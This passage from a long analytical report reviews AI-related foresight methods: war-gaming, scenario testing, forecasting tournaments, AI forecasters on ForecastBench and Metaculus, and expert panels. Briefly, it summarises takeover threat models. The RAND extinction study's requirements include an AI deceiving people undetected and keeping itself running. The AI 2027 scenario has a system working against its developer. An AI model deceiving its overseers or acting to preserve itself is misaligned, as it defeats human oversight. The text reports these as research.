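The political scientist Eric Sangar (2025) makes a stronger version of this complaint in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*. He discusses a scenario in which people retreat into closed digital worlds, civilian institutions can do nothing, and the army reunites the country. He argues that such stories encourage the public to accept a larger political role for the armed forces. The first collection was a bestseller, and Fayet and Férey also call the programme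 a marketing tool. But sales and friendly reviews don't show that readers came to want a more powerful army, and Sangar doesn't measure whether they did. He is still right about the sponsor, since a ministry that pays for stories about threats is likely to get, or to publish, stories in which the ministry is needed.

France's public audit office reviewed the ministry's foresight work from 2017 to 2024. According to Theatrum Belli's *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées*, a summary of its findings, the Red Team cost €5.83 million and RADAR €2.61 million. The auditors thought both useful for making people aware of the improbable, but found their effects hard to measure and wanted more of the money to go to research.

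The auditors also listed developments that had surprised the ministry despite its planners' writing, including small armed drones, reusable rockets, full-scale war in Ukraine and hostility to France in Africa. The list covers the work of roughly 2,000 people, so the novelists bear little of the blame. Foreseeing these developments did not require imagining technology that did not yet exist. Small drones were on sale in ordinary shops long before they became common weapons. The ministry may have needed closer study of the next few years more than wilder stories about 2060.

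### Playing out an AI crisis

Tabletop exercises about AI usually cover a much shorter period. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, which the group has run in more than 30 versions. It opens in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Players have included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional aides and journalists.

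Most games end with the development of superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war.

Those frequencies aren't probabilities, because the designers choose a starting point at which governments are likely to consider extreme measures, and the players expect something to happen. This bias towards drama is hard to remove, because players would learn little from a game in which nothing goes wrong. The games and the scenario also can't confirm each other, since the early games shaped the scenario and the later ones start from it.

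In Intelligence Rising, a similar game created by researchers including Shahar Avin and Ross Gruetzemacher, players lead rival states and technology companies through several years of AI development. In 2024 its organisers reported from 43 games that races between teams were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements that proved fragile. These are the facilitators' own observations of a game whose rules they wrote, and if those rules reward whoever develops AI first, they are partly responsible for the races.

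RAND has adapted its "Day After" format, first used for nuclear crises, to AI. In a scenario it published in 2025, players act as senior American officials during a wave of deadly cyberattacks, without knowing at first that uncontrolled AI systems are responsible. The players' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed. A government could use that finding without believing the scenario, because officials will need to identify an attacker quickly whether it is a state, a gang or a machine. In Canada, the think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office in spring 2025, which it describes in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

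The best evidence that playing a role helps people make predictions comes from older experiments on other topics. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong disguised nine real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over water. Their 2011 paper compared ways of predicting what the parties had decided.

| Method | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
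| Students think about each party's point of view | 33% |
| Naval postgraduates do the same | 31% |
| Groups of students play the parties and negotiate | 60% |

Thinking hard about an opponent barely beat chance at predicting how a conflict would end, while acting out the conflict roughly doubled the success rate. If that carries over to AI, a lone writer imagining an enemy should be a poorer guide than a group whose members can block one another's plans. It may not carry over, because the conflicts had known parties and a short list of possible outcomes, while a game about superintelligence includes an AI player whose behaviour nobody has been able to observe.

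### Trying out a policy in a story

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed using scenarios to test policy advice. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone recommending a policy to write a believable story in which it makes things better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. The group compares the story to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which should be required but isn't enough on its own to win the contract.

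The company's call-back rule is a simple example. After getting a video call, the clerk rings the executive on the known number, so the thieves might ask the company beforehand to change the number on file. Working through the story shows that the rule also needs a safe procedure for changing numbers, which is easy to overlook when the policy is a single line in a handbook.

AI Futures Project found a gap of this kind in its own plans while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. It realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It then added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its real policy priorities to match.

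Its example of a policy that fails is legal liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027* the leading company has a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may be working against it, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control, or stop and lose its lead. The group sees no point at which a liability law would change that choice. It accepts that the law might matter in other stories, such as one where the main danger comes from criminals using AI, but then the law's defenders should say how likely that story is.

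A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a capable writer can invent a happy ending for almost any policy. If several supporters try and none can make the story work, the policy probably has a problem, though the fault may lie with the scenario. One reader objected to the assumption that everyone follows their interests, because national leaders also act on pride and impulse.

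The larger risk is testing every policy against one storyline. The AI Futures Project warns that writers may become attached to a scenario because they have described it in detail, which is consistent with the experiments on imagining an outcome. It recommends writing several scenarios and choosing policies that work in many of them.

Even a careful single storyline has a problem that its writers can't solve. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with one of the scenario's authors, gives the example of a shocking event with a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month the likeliest outcome is that it doesn't happen, so a writer who always picks the likeliest next step will leave it out. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one such event is

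1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%.

A story without shocks is too calm, but any particular shock a writer includes will almost certainly be the wrong one or come in the wrong month. Lifland thought *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more shocks, so drama is not always a mistake. He also gave only about a 10% to 20% chance that the AI would have the particular goals described in the story.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties about AI into five contrasting futures. It leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can try the same policy in each future. The scenarios are suitable for testing a policy, but officials could not give them probabilities that add up to 100%, because the scenarios can overlap and the real future may contain parts of several.

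### Asking what extinction would require

In a RAND study published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon started with an outcome, human extinction through AI, and asked what would have to be true for each route to lead there. Most screening instead starts with a scenario and asks whether it could happen. They framed the work as an attempt to disprove the claim that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

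They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate interference with the climate. Humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, so killing nearly everyone would not be enough. They thought nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction. They could not rule out the other two routes, though both would be immensely difficult and would probably give people time to respond. All the routes shared four requirements. The AI would need to

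- have extinction as an objective
- control the physical systems involved
- persuade or deceive people into helping, without being caught
- keep itself running after the people who maintained it were gone.

The scenario requires all four items on the list, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. Multiplying separate estimates for the four would give too low a figure, as it did for the video-call fraud, because an AI able to do one of these things would probably be better at the others too. Vermeer and his colleagues did not estimate a probability, but their method shows what to monitor and identifies precautions that also help against human attackers, such as better detection of disease outbreaks.

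Extinction is a very strict test, however. A disaster that killed a billion people would not meet it, and neither would a permanent loss of human control. The first requirement, that the AI aims to cause extinction, also fits only some of the scenarios that worry researchers. Many of them expect an AI to harm people as a side effect of pursuing something else. And human analysts can show that a route to extinction exists more easily than they can show that none does, because a more capable planner might find one they missed.

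A ministry could use the same reverse method on ordinary threats, where it works better. Payment fraud, for example, has few, familiar requirements, and past cases show which of them thieves have managed without.

### Whether the exercises improve decisions

Most evaluations record what participants or organisers thought. AI Futures Project says that it and many of its players found the game helpful. Many of the 18 papers that Wright and colleagues introduce rely on case studies of a single organisation or region. One of those studies tried to move Tasmania away from old economic habits, using partly written scenarios and a Delphi survey to save senior participants' time. The project had less effect than its organisers expected. Their published account of that result is more informative than another report that participants were satisfied.

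A few researchers have used comparisons to test the effects of scenarios. In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported field experiments in which transport specialists judged long-term investments before and after working with scenarios. The specialists favoured an investment more after a scenario that suited it and less after one that did not, and using several scenarios moved them towards more flexible investments. Their confidence did not fall overall. Nobody could yet know whether their new choices were better.

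In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the method on students assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and it reduced their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism did. That helps if the plan is weak, but a premortem could also reduce confidence in a good plan.

The sponsor can also overrule an unwelcome result. In Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper led the enemy side and sank much of the US fleet at the start. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and he stepped down in protest. They had some reason to do this, since thousands of troops were waiting to carry out the rest of the exercise, but the final result no longer showed whether the US plan would have survived the attack.

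Red teams produce their best evidence when they can attack a real system. Fayet and Férey describe Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which hackers from the US National Security Agency got into the Defense Department's network within four days. Because the attackers could have failed, their success was good evidence of a weakness. The following year, President Clinton's administration included cyberattacks in a directive on unconventional threats.

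No one can test most of an AI scenario in this way, because it depends on what governments, companies and criminals choose to do. Organisers could still ask players to forecast a few dated events before and after the game, and score both sets of forecasts. If the later forecasts were more accurate across enough exercises, that would be evidence that playing helps.

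## Forecasting tournaments with people and machines

Forecasting tournaments score the probabilities people give for events happening by a set date. AI systems now compete too, and by late 2026 the best were about as accurate as the best people on tournament questions. Few of those questions resemble the ones a ministry would ask about an AI scenario.

### From a worry to a probability

Suppose a ministry fears that AI agents will break into an electricity company and cut off the power. A superforecaster would first turn this into a question that someone can settle: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will a national cybersecurity agency report that a cyberattack cut off customers' electricity and that AI agents carried out most of it?" The answer would be no if the agency kept the attackers' methods secret, so a yes is slightly less likely than the event the ministry fears.

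The forecaster then looks for a base rate. Hackers cut off customers' electricity in Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and 2022. Three cases in the eleven years to 2025 make about 0.27 a year. If such attacks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in two years is

1 − e^(−0.27 × 2) ≈ 42%.

A forecaster considering a country at peace might leave out the attacks on Ukraine, which leaves no cases in eleven years. That doesn't mean the risk is zero, so a standard rule adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without to the record. This gives a probability of 1/13 a year, or about 15% over two years. The question covers attacks anywhere, so the forecaster starts at 40%, near the higher figure.

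The forecaster then adjusts for the details of the case. They might guess that there is a 20% chance both that AI agents would do most of the work in such an attack and that an agency would say so, which brings the forecast down to 8%. The recent rise in attacks run by AI agents is a reason to raise that figure, though agencies also tend to say little about methods, which is a reason to lower it.

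Good forecasters revise their forecasts as time passes and news arrives. If 2027 passes without such an attack and nothing else changes, only half the time is left, so an 8% forecast should drop to about 4%. Suppose instead that, while the forecast is still 8%, an agency reports that AI agents reached a utility's control systems without causing a blackout. If the forecaster thinks such a report is three times as likely when a blackout is coming as when it is not, the odds rise from 8:92 to 24:92, a probability of 21%.

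Finally, someone combines the forecasts of several people, usually by taking the median or an average. An average is often too close to 50%, because each person has only part of the evidence and hedges for the rest. The Good Judgment Project corrected for this by pushing the average p away from 50% with a formula of this kind:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is greater than 1.

If a = 2, the formula raises an average forecast of 70% to 84% and lowers one of 8% to less than 1%. A ministry should be careful about using it on unlikely threats, because it can make a real danger look negligible.

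### What the Good Judgment Project showed

Tetlock, who led the project with Barbara Mellers, reports that its combined forecasts beat those of an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other university teams. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

The project also tested some of the steps. Volunteers it randomly assigned to teams did better than those who worked alone. People who revised their forecasts often and by small amounts were more accurate than those who made a few large changes. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues showed that rounding the forecasts into a few broad bands, as intelligence agencies do with phrases like "very likely", made them less accurate, and that superforecasters lost the most accuracy.

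The popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets rests on a comparison between the project's best combined forecasts and a prediction market that the analysts ran on a classified network, where people bet on events and the price served as a probability. The project did about a third better, but the analysts' market had few active traders, so the gap may have more to do with the market than with what the analysts knew.

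The tournament's questions usually closed between a month and a year after they opened, and the organisers picked questions for which a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well people can forecast threats three years away, or the many threats on a ministry's list that have a 1% or 2% chance. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

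### Turning a story into a set of questions

A single question covers only a small part of a scenario, and the most important questions often take too long to settle. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) suggested writing several scenarios and then a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would indicate which scenario was coming true. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described a similar method in *Future Indices*. They broke a broad issue, relations between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley, into measurable trends so that a crowd could forecast each one and analysts could combine the forecasts.

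The power-cut scenario shows how this might work. Suppose the ministry describes two futures, one in which attackers using AI pull ahead and one in which defenders keep up. A panel estimates how likely three events are in each future, and other forecasters estimate how likely each event is overall. All the numbers are invented.

| Event by the end of 2027 | If attackers pull ahead | If defenders keep up | Overall forecast | Implied chance that attackers pull ahead |
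|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency finds AI agents inside a utility's control systems | 60% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Utilities take longer to repair serious software flaws than in 2026 | 70% | 30% | 46% | 40% |
| A large insurer stops covering attacks run by AI | 40% | 10% | 16% | 20% |

If w is the chance that attackers pull ahead, the overall forecast for the first event should be 60% × w + 20% × (1 − w). Setting that equal to 30% gives w = 25%. The three events give different values of w because the forecasts are rough and because the real future may match neither description. The ministry can update their average, 28%, every month, and the outcomes of the three events will be known within a year or so. However, the average depends on the panel's estimates in the middle columns, which nobody can score unless the ministry later decides which of the two futures happened.

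Conditional trees are a way of finding the most useful questions. The method asks how much an answer would change someone's forecast of the outcome they care about. Suppose a forecaster gives the blackout 8%. She sees a 25% chance that an agency will report AI agents inside a utility's control systems by the end of 2027. The report would raise her forecast to 20%, and its absence would lower it to 4%. These figures are consistent, because

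0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%.

The answer would move her forecast by 6 percentage points on average. A question about whether AI will set a new record on a hacking test might attract more attention. But if she is 90% sure it will, and a record would raise her forecast only to 8.2%, the answer would move it by less than half a point on average.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tested the method in 2024 on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then said how the answer to each would change their views. The average question due by 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Informativeness here means how much the answers would change the eight superforecasters' views, and they could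 be wrong about what the answers mean. The result still suggests that popular questions are poor indicators of the scenarios people worry about.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute's largest test of forecasts about AI and other dangers, ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's work. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped other people forecast better.

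By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the settled AI questions were about well-known tests, and both groups had thought the results unlikely.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
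| The score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad gold came in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected it in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% earns a Brier score of

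(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95,

which is close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' 8.6% earns 0.84. Across all four outcomes the averages are about 0.82 and 0.58, against 0.25 for always answering 50%.

One bad miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, since about one in 43 events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% will happen. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts'. But they all resulted from faster AI progress than forecasters expected. A forecaster who misjudged the pace of AI would have missed on every question, so the four results are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

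Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on the four AI tests but less accurate on the climate questions. A ministry therefore has no clear reason to trust experts over superforecasters in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. As in the older foresight surveys, forecasters were too optimistic about technology that needs factories and customers.

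Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from luck. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

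Even so, a rule that predicts no change would have given AI no chance of an olympiad gold, so it would not have helped a ministry that needed to prepare for AI able to do advanced mathematics.

The organisers had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. The institute later compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions about 2024 with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all near zero.

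A larger batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Given the results on those four AI tests, the 1% in particular looks too low.

### How ForecastBench tests AI systems

The easiest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask it about past events that happened after its training data ends. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results from such a test for a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The weakness of this method is that information about the outcomes can leak to the model. Developers don't always know exactly where a model's knowledge stops, and a search for old news can turn up a page that someone edited after the event.

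ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking only about future events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. Every two weeks, software drew 1,000 questions from a bank that it updated each night. Some came from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The software generated the others from databases using templates, for example asking whether the number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10% by a given date. For these "dataset" questions, forecasters gave probabilities for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

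For comparison, 39 superforecasters spent nine days in July 2024 on 200 of the questions, and 500 members of the public answered a survey.

| Forecaster, 2024 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.096 |
| Public (median forecast) | 0.121 |
| Best AI model that saw the market price | 0.122 |
| Best AI model that did not | 0.136 |

The models were also asked about pairs of events, such as whether both would happen. A scenario with several linked steps is a larger version of the same problem. On a set that included these pairs, the best model scored 0.130 and superforecasters scored 0.076. Karger and colleagues estimated the superforecasters' answers for the pairs by multiplying their forecasts for the separate events. This probably understates how well people would have done, because multiplying ignores any link between the events.

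The gap then narrowed quickly. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. By January 2026 superforecasters led by 0.017, about a year of progress at the recent rate. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, extrapolates the trend to parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

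By then outside teams could enter their own systems, and the best ones used steps familiar to superforecasters. xAI let its model search the web and run calculations, then averaged eight forecasts for each question. Cassi, a forecasting company, had its system break each question into smaller ones, look up recent news, and collect forecasts from several models. Another model then reviewed their reasoning and produced the final forecast.

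In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Cassi's system ranked highest among the AI entries, and for the first time an AI ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. A test for a difference between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would often produce a gap that large by chance. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were about 0.15. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The institute wrote that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

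### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is the most forceful reply. The company grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its main objection is that the superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving and answered different questions. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty, but the institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

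The company adds that its forecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts until a question closes. The institute let the 39 superforecasters see one another's reasoning for part of the nine days, but they could not update their forecasts afterwards. Some superforecasters raised similar doubts in a survey the institute published in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who pointed out that if enough AI systems try, one will eventually pass the mark by chance.

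The adjustment can also confuse readers of the leaderboard. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The leaderboard gives 50 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect forecasts, and it resets this scale as new questions settle. The new questions had been harder to predict, so everyone's score dropped. The April figures were correct, but they are not comparable with the August ones.

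A more basic objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives each forecaster the market's price for a question, as it stood ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment pointed out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Cassi's method openly includes a step in which a model reviews any forecast that is far from the market's and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the method's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

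Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, that on 11 August a forecaster who submitted the price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the index.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

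The test models did little better than a coin toss when they were not shown the price, and when they were shown it, they did worse than if they had repeated it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they had seen. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested. Cassi and the superforecasters would each pass the test if it were run on them alone, and Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

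*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus, reached a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of the benchmark. The leading models added almost no information to the market price, and larger models did no better. The superforecasters, who took part in one round, added at least ten times as much.

The superforecasters could also see the market price, and some of their written explanations mention it. Their advantage over the market was measured on only 57 settled questions. A model whose forecast is close to the market price may also have reached that forecast independently. There is strong evidence that most AI entries add nothing to a market, but much weaker evidence on whether the best one does.

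Good Judgment also cites a test in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with market prices and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI's forecasts matched the market prices, which it said it relied on. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters' probability of a cut stayed at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the Brier scores for forecasts of 100% and 92% differ by only 0.006, so one such decision shows very little about who forecasts better.

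Copying market prices matters a great deal in screening, because most scenarios on a ministry's list have no market price. It matters less for someone who wants the best available number on a question that already has a market.

### The latest results from Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate contest in which professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same questions as AI bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts until the bots have answered, so the bots cannot copy them, though they may still find market prices elsewhere. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026) that the ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question.

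For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. The last column shows each season's average score converted back into probabilities.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | About 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | About 9% lower |
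| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | About 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | About 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | About 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About 0.3% lower |

"18% lower" means that if the professionals gave the outcome 50%, the bots gave it about 41%. The last two gaps are far too small to distinguish from luck. On a combined leaderboard, individual professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

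Results from ForecastBench and Metaculus both indicate that the best AI systems now forecast almost as well as the best people, and the Metaculus comparison uses human forecasts made in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would address the complaint that ForecastBench's human baseline is old.

Results in public tournaments have moved the same way. In August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone, and bots held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, a year after writing that it could not compete with them. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but he compares the tournament results to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that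 AI forecasters match people.

### Events with no precedent

These contests provide much less evidence about forecasting rare or unfamiliar events. By Dominus's count, half the market questions on ForecastBench had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the outcomes nearly certain. Most of the benchmark's other questions require forecasters to extend a data series. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms, in which the crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

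Asking more questions of the usual kind won't solve this, because errors about unlikely events barely change forecasters' scores. Suppose two forecasters assess a series of unrelated threats, each with a true chance of 3%. One always says 3%, and the other always says 1%. The first forecaster's average Brier score will be better by only 0.0004, and it would take about 1,200 threats to distinguish a gap that small from luck. Yet a company might reasonably pay for a defence if the chance is 3% but not if it is 1%.

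In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, tried two commercial AI forecasters on questions that will not be resolved for years. The systems put the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, while a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. The systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander supports such a treaty and did not accept these figures. He thought the question lay outside what AI forecasters are good at, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the first answer that challenged him.

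His doubt has some support. Agreement among forecasters who rely on similar base rates is weak evidence, and the superforecasters of 2022 also agreed that AI would not win an olympiad gold any time soon. Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most tournament questions, but for questions about AI it encourages the same reliance on the status quo that misled people in 2022.

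Machines have a clear cost advantage for screening. Alexander's question about colds took five minutes and cost $8, while human superforecasters can take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. de Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know why an event is likely and what would change that. A ministry could put 50 questions about the power-cut scenario to an AI system every week for about $400, ask how each answer would change under a different policy, and score the short-term forecasts once the outcomes are known.

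People can also use AI to improve their own forecasts. In an experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people answered forecasting questions, and those who could consult an assistant built on GPT-4 were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker assistant that offered no forecasts. Even a version instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates helped. The benefit may have come partly from having to argue with the assistant, and members of a panel could get that by arguing with each other.

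## Panels and surveys about the future of AI

Few tournament questions cover what AI will be able to do in five or ten years, or how it will affect jobs and safety. Officials who want numbers on these subjects usually rely on surveys of experts. Some researchers now repeatedly survey the same people, using questions with deadlines and rules for deciding the answers, and events have already settled a few of those questions.

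### Asking the same people every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the institute behind the 2022 tournament started in June 2025. Of its 339 experts, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The organisers send out a new "wave" of questions roughly every month and plan to continue until 2028. For most quantities, panellists give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the true figure. They explain their reasons in writing.

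Unlike a Delphi survey, which repeats its questions within one exercise, LEAP returns to a question after months to see whether opinions have moved.

The panel's experts disagree widely. Asked in 2025 whether AI would help solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, about half the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

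The experts' professions made surprisingly little difference to their answers. The organisers compared the four professions in pairs on questions about AI progress, and 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. A ministry therefore gains little by consulting a mix of economists and engineers, though it would lose a lot by asking only one expert from either profession.

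### The upward revision of 2026

In the first wave, panellists rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. A 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and a 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is a 10. The organisers asked again in wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages for people who answered both times.

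| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered both times, so the rise reflects a change of opinion, though a small one. Among experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their estimate by more than a point and 11% lowered it by that much. The superforecasters moved most, which halved the gap between them and the experts.

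Nobody can score these answers precisely, because no measurement settles whether AI is an 8 or a 9. The direction of later revisions could still be informative, because forecasters who have taken all the available news into account should not be able to predict which way they will revise next. If the averages keep rising wave after wave, the panel is probably reacting too slowly to news.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

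Some of LEAP's dated forecasts soon proved wrong. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, though, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. One reader pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three.

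In wave 8 the panel forecast the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by METR. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. The median expert also thought AI would take until 2030 to manage eight-hour tasks. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so AI would get there in early 2027 even if the figure doubled only every seven months.

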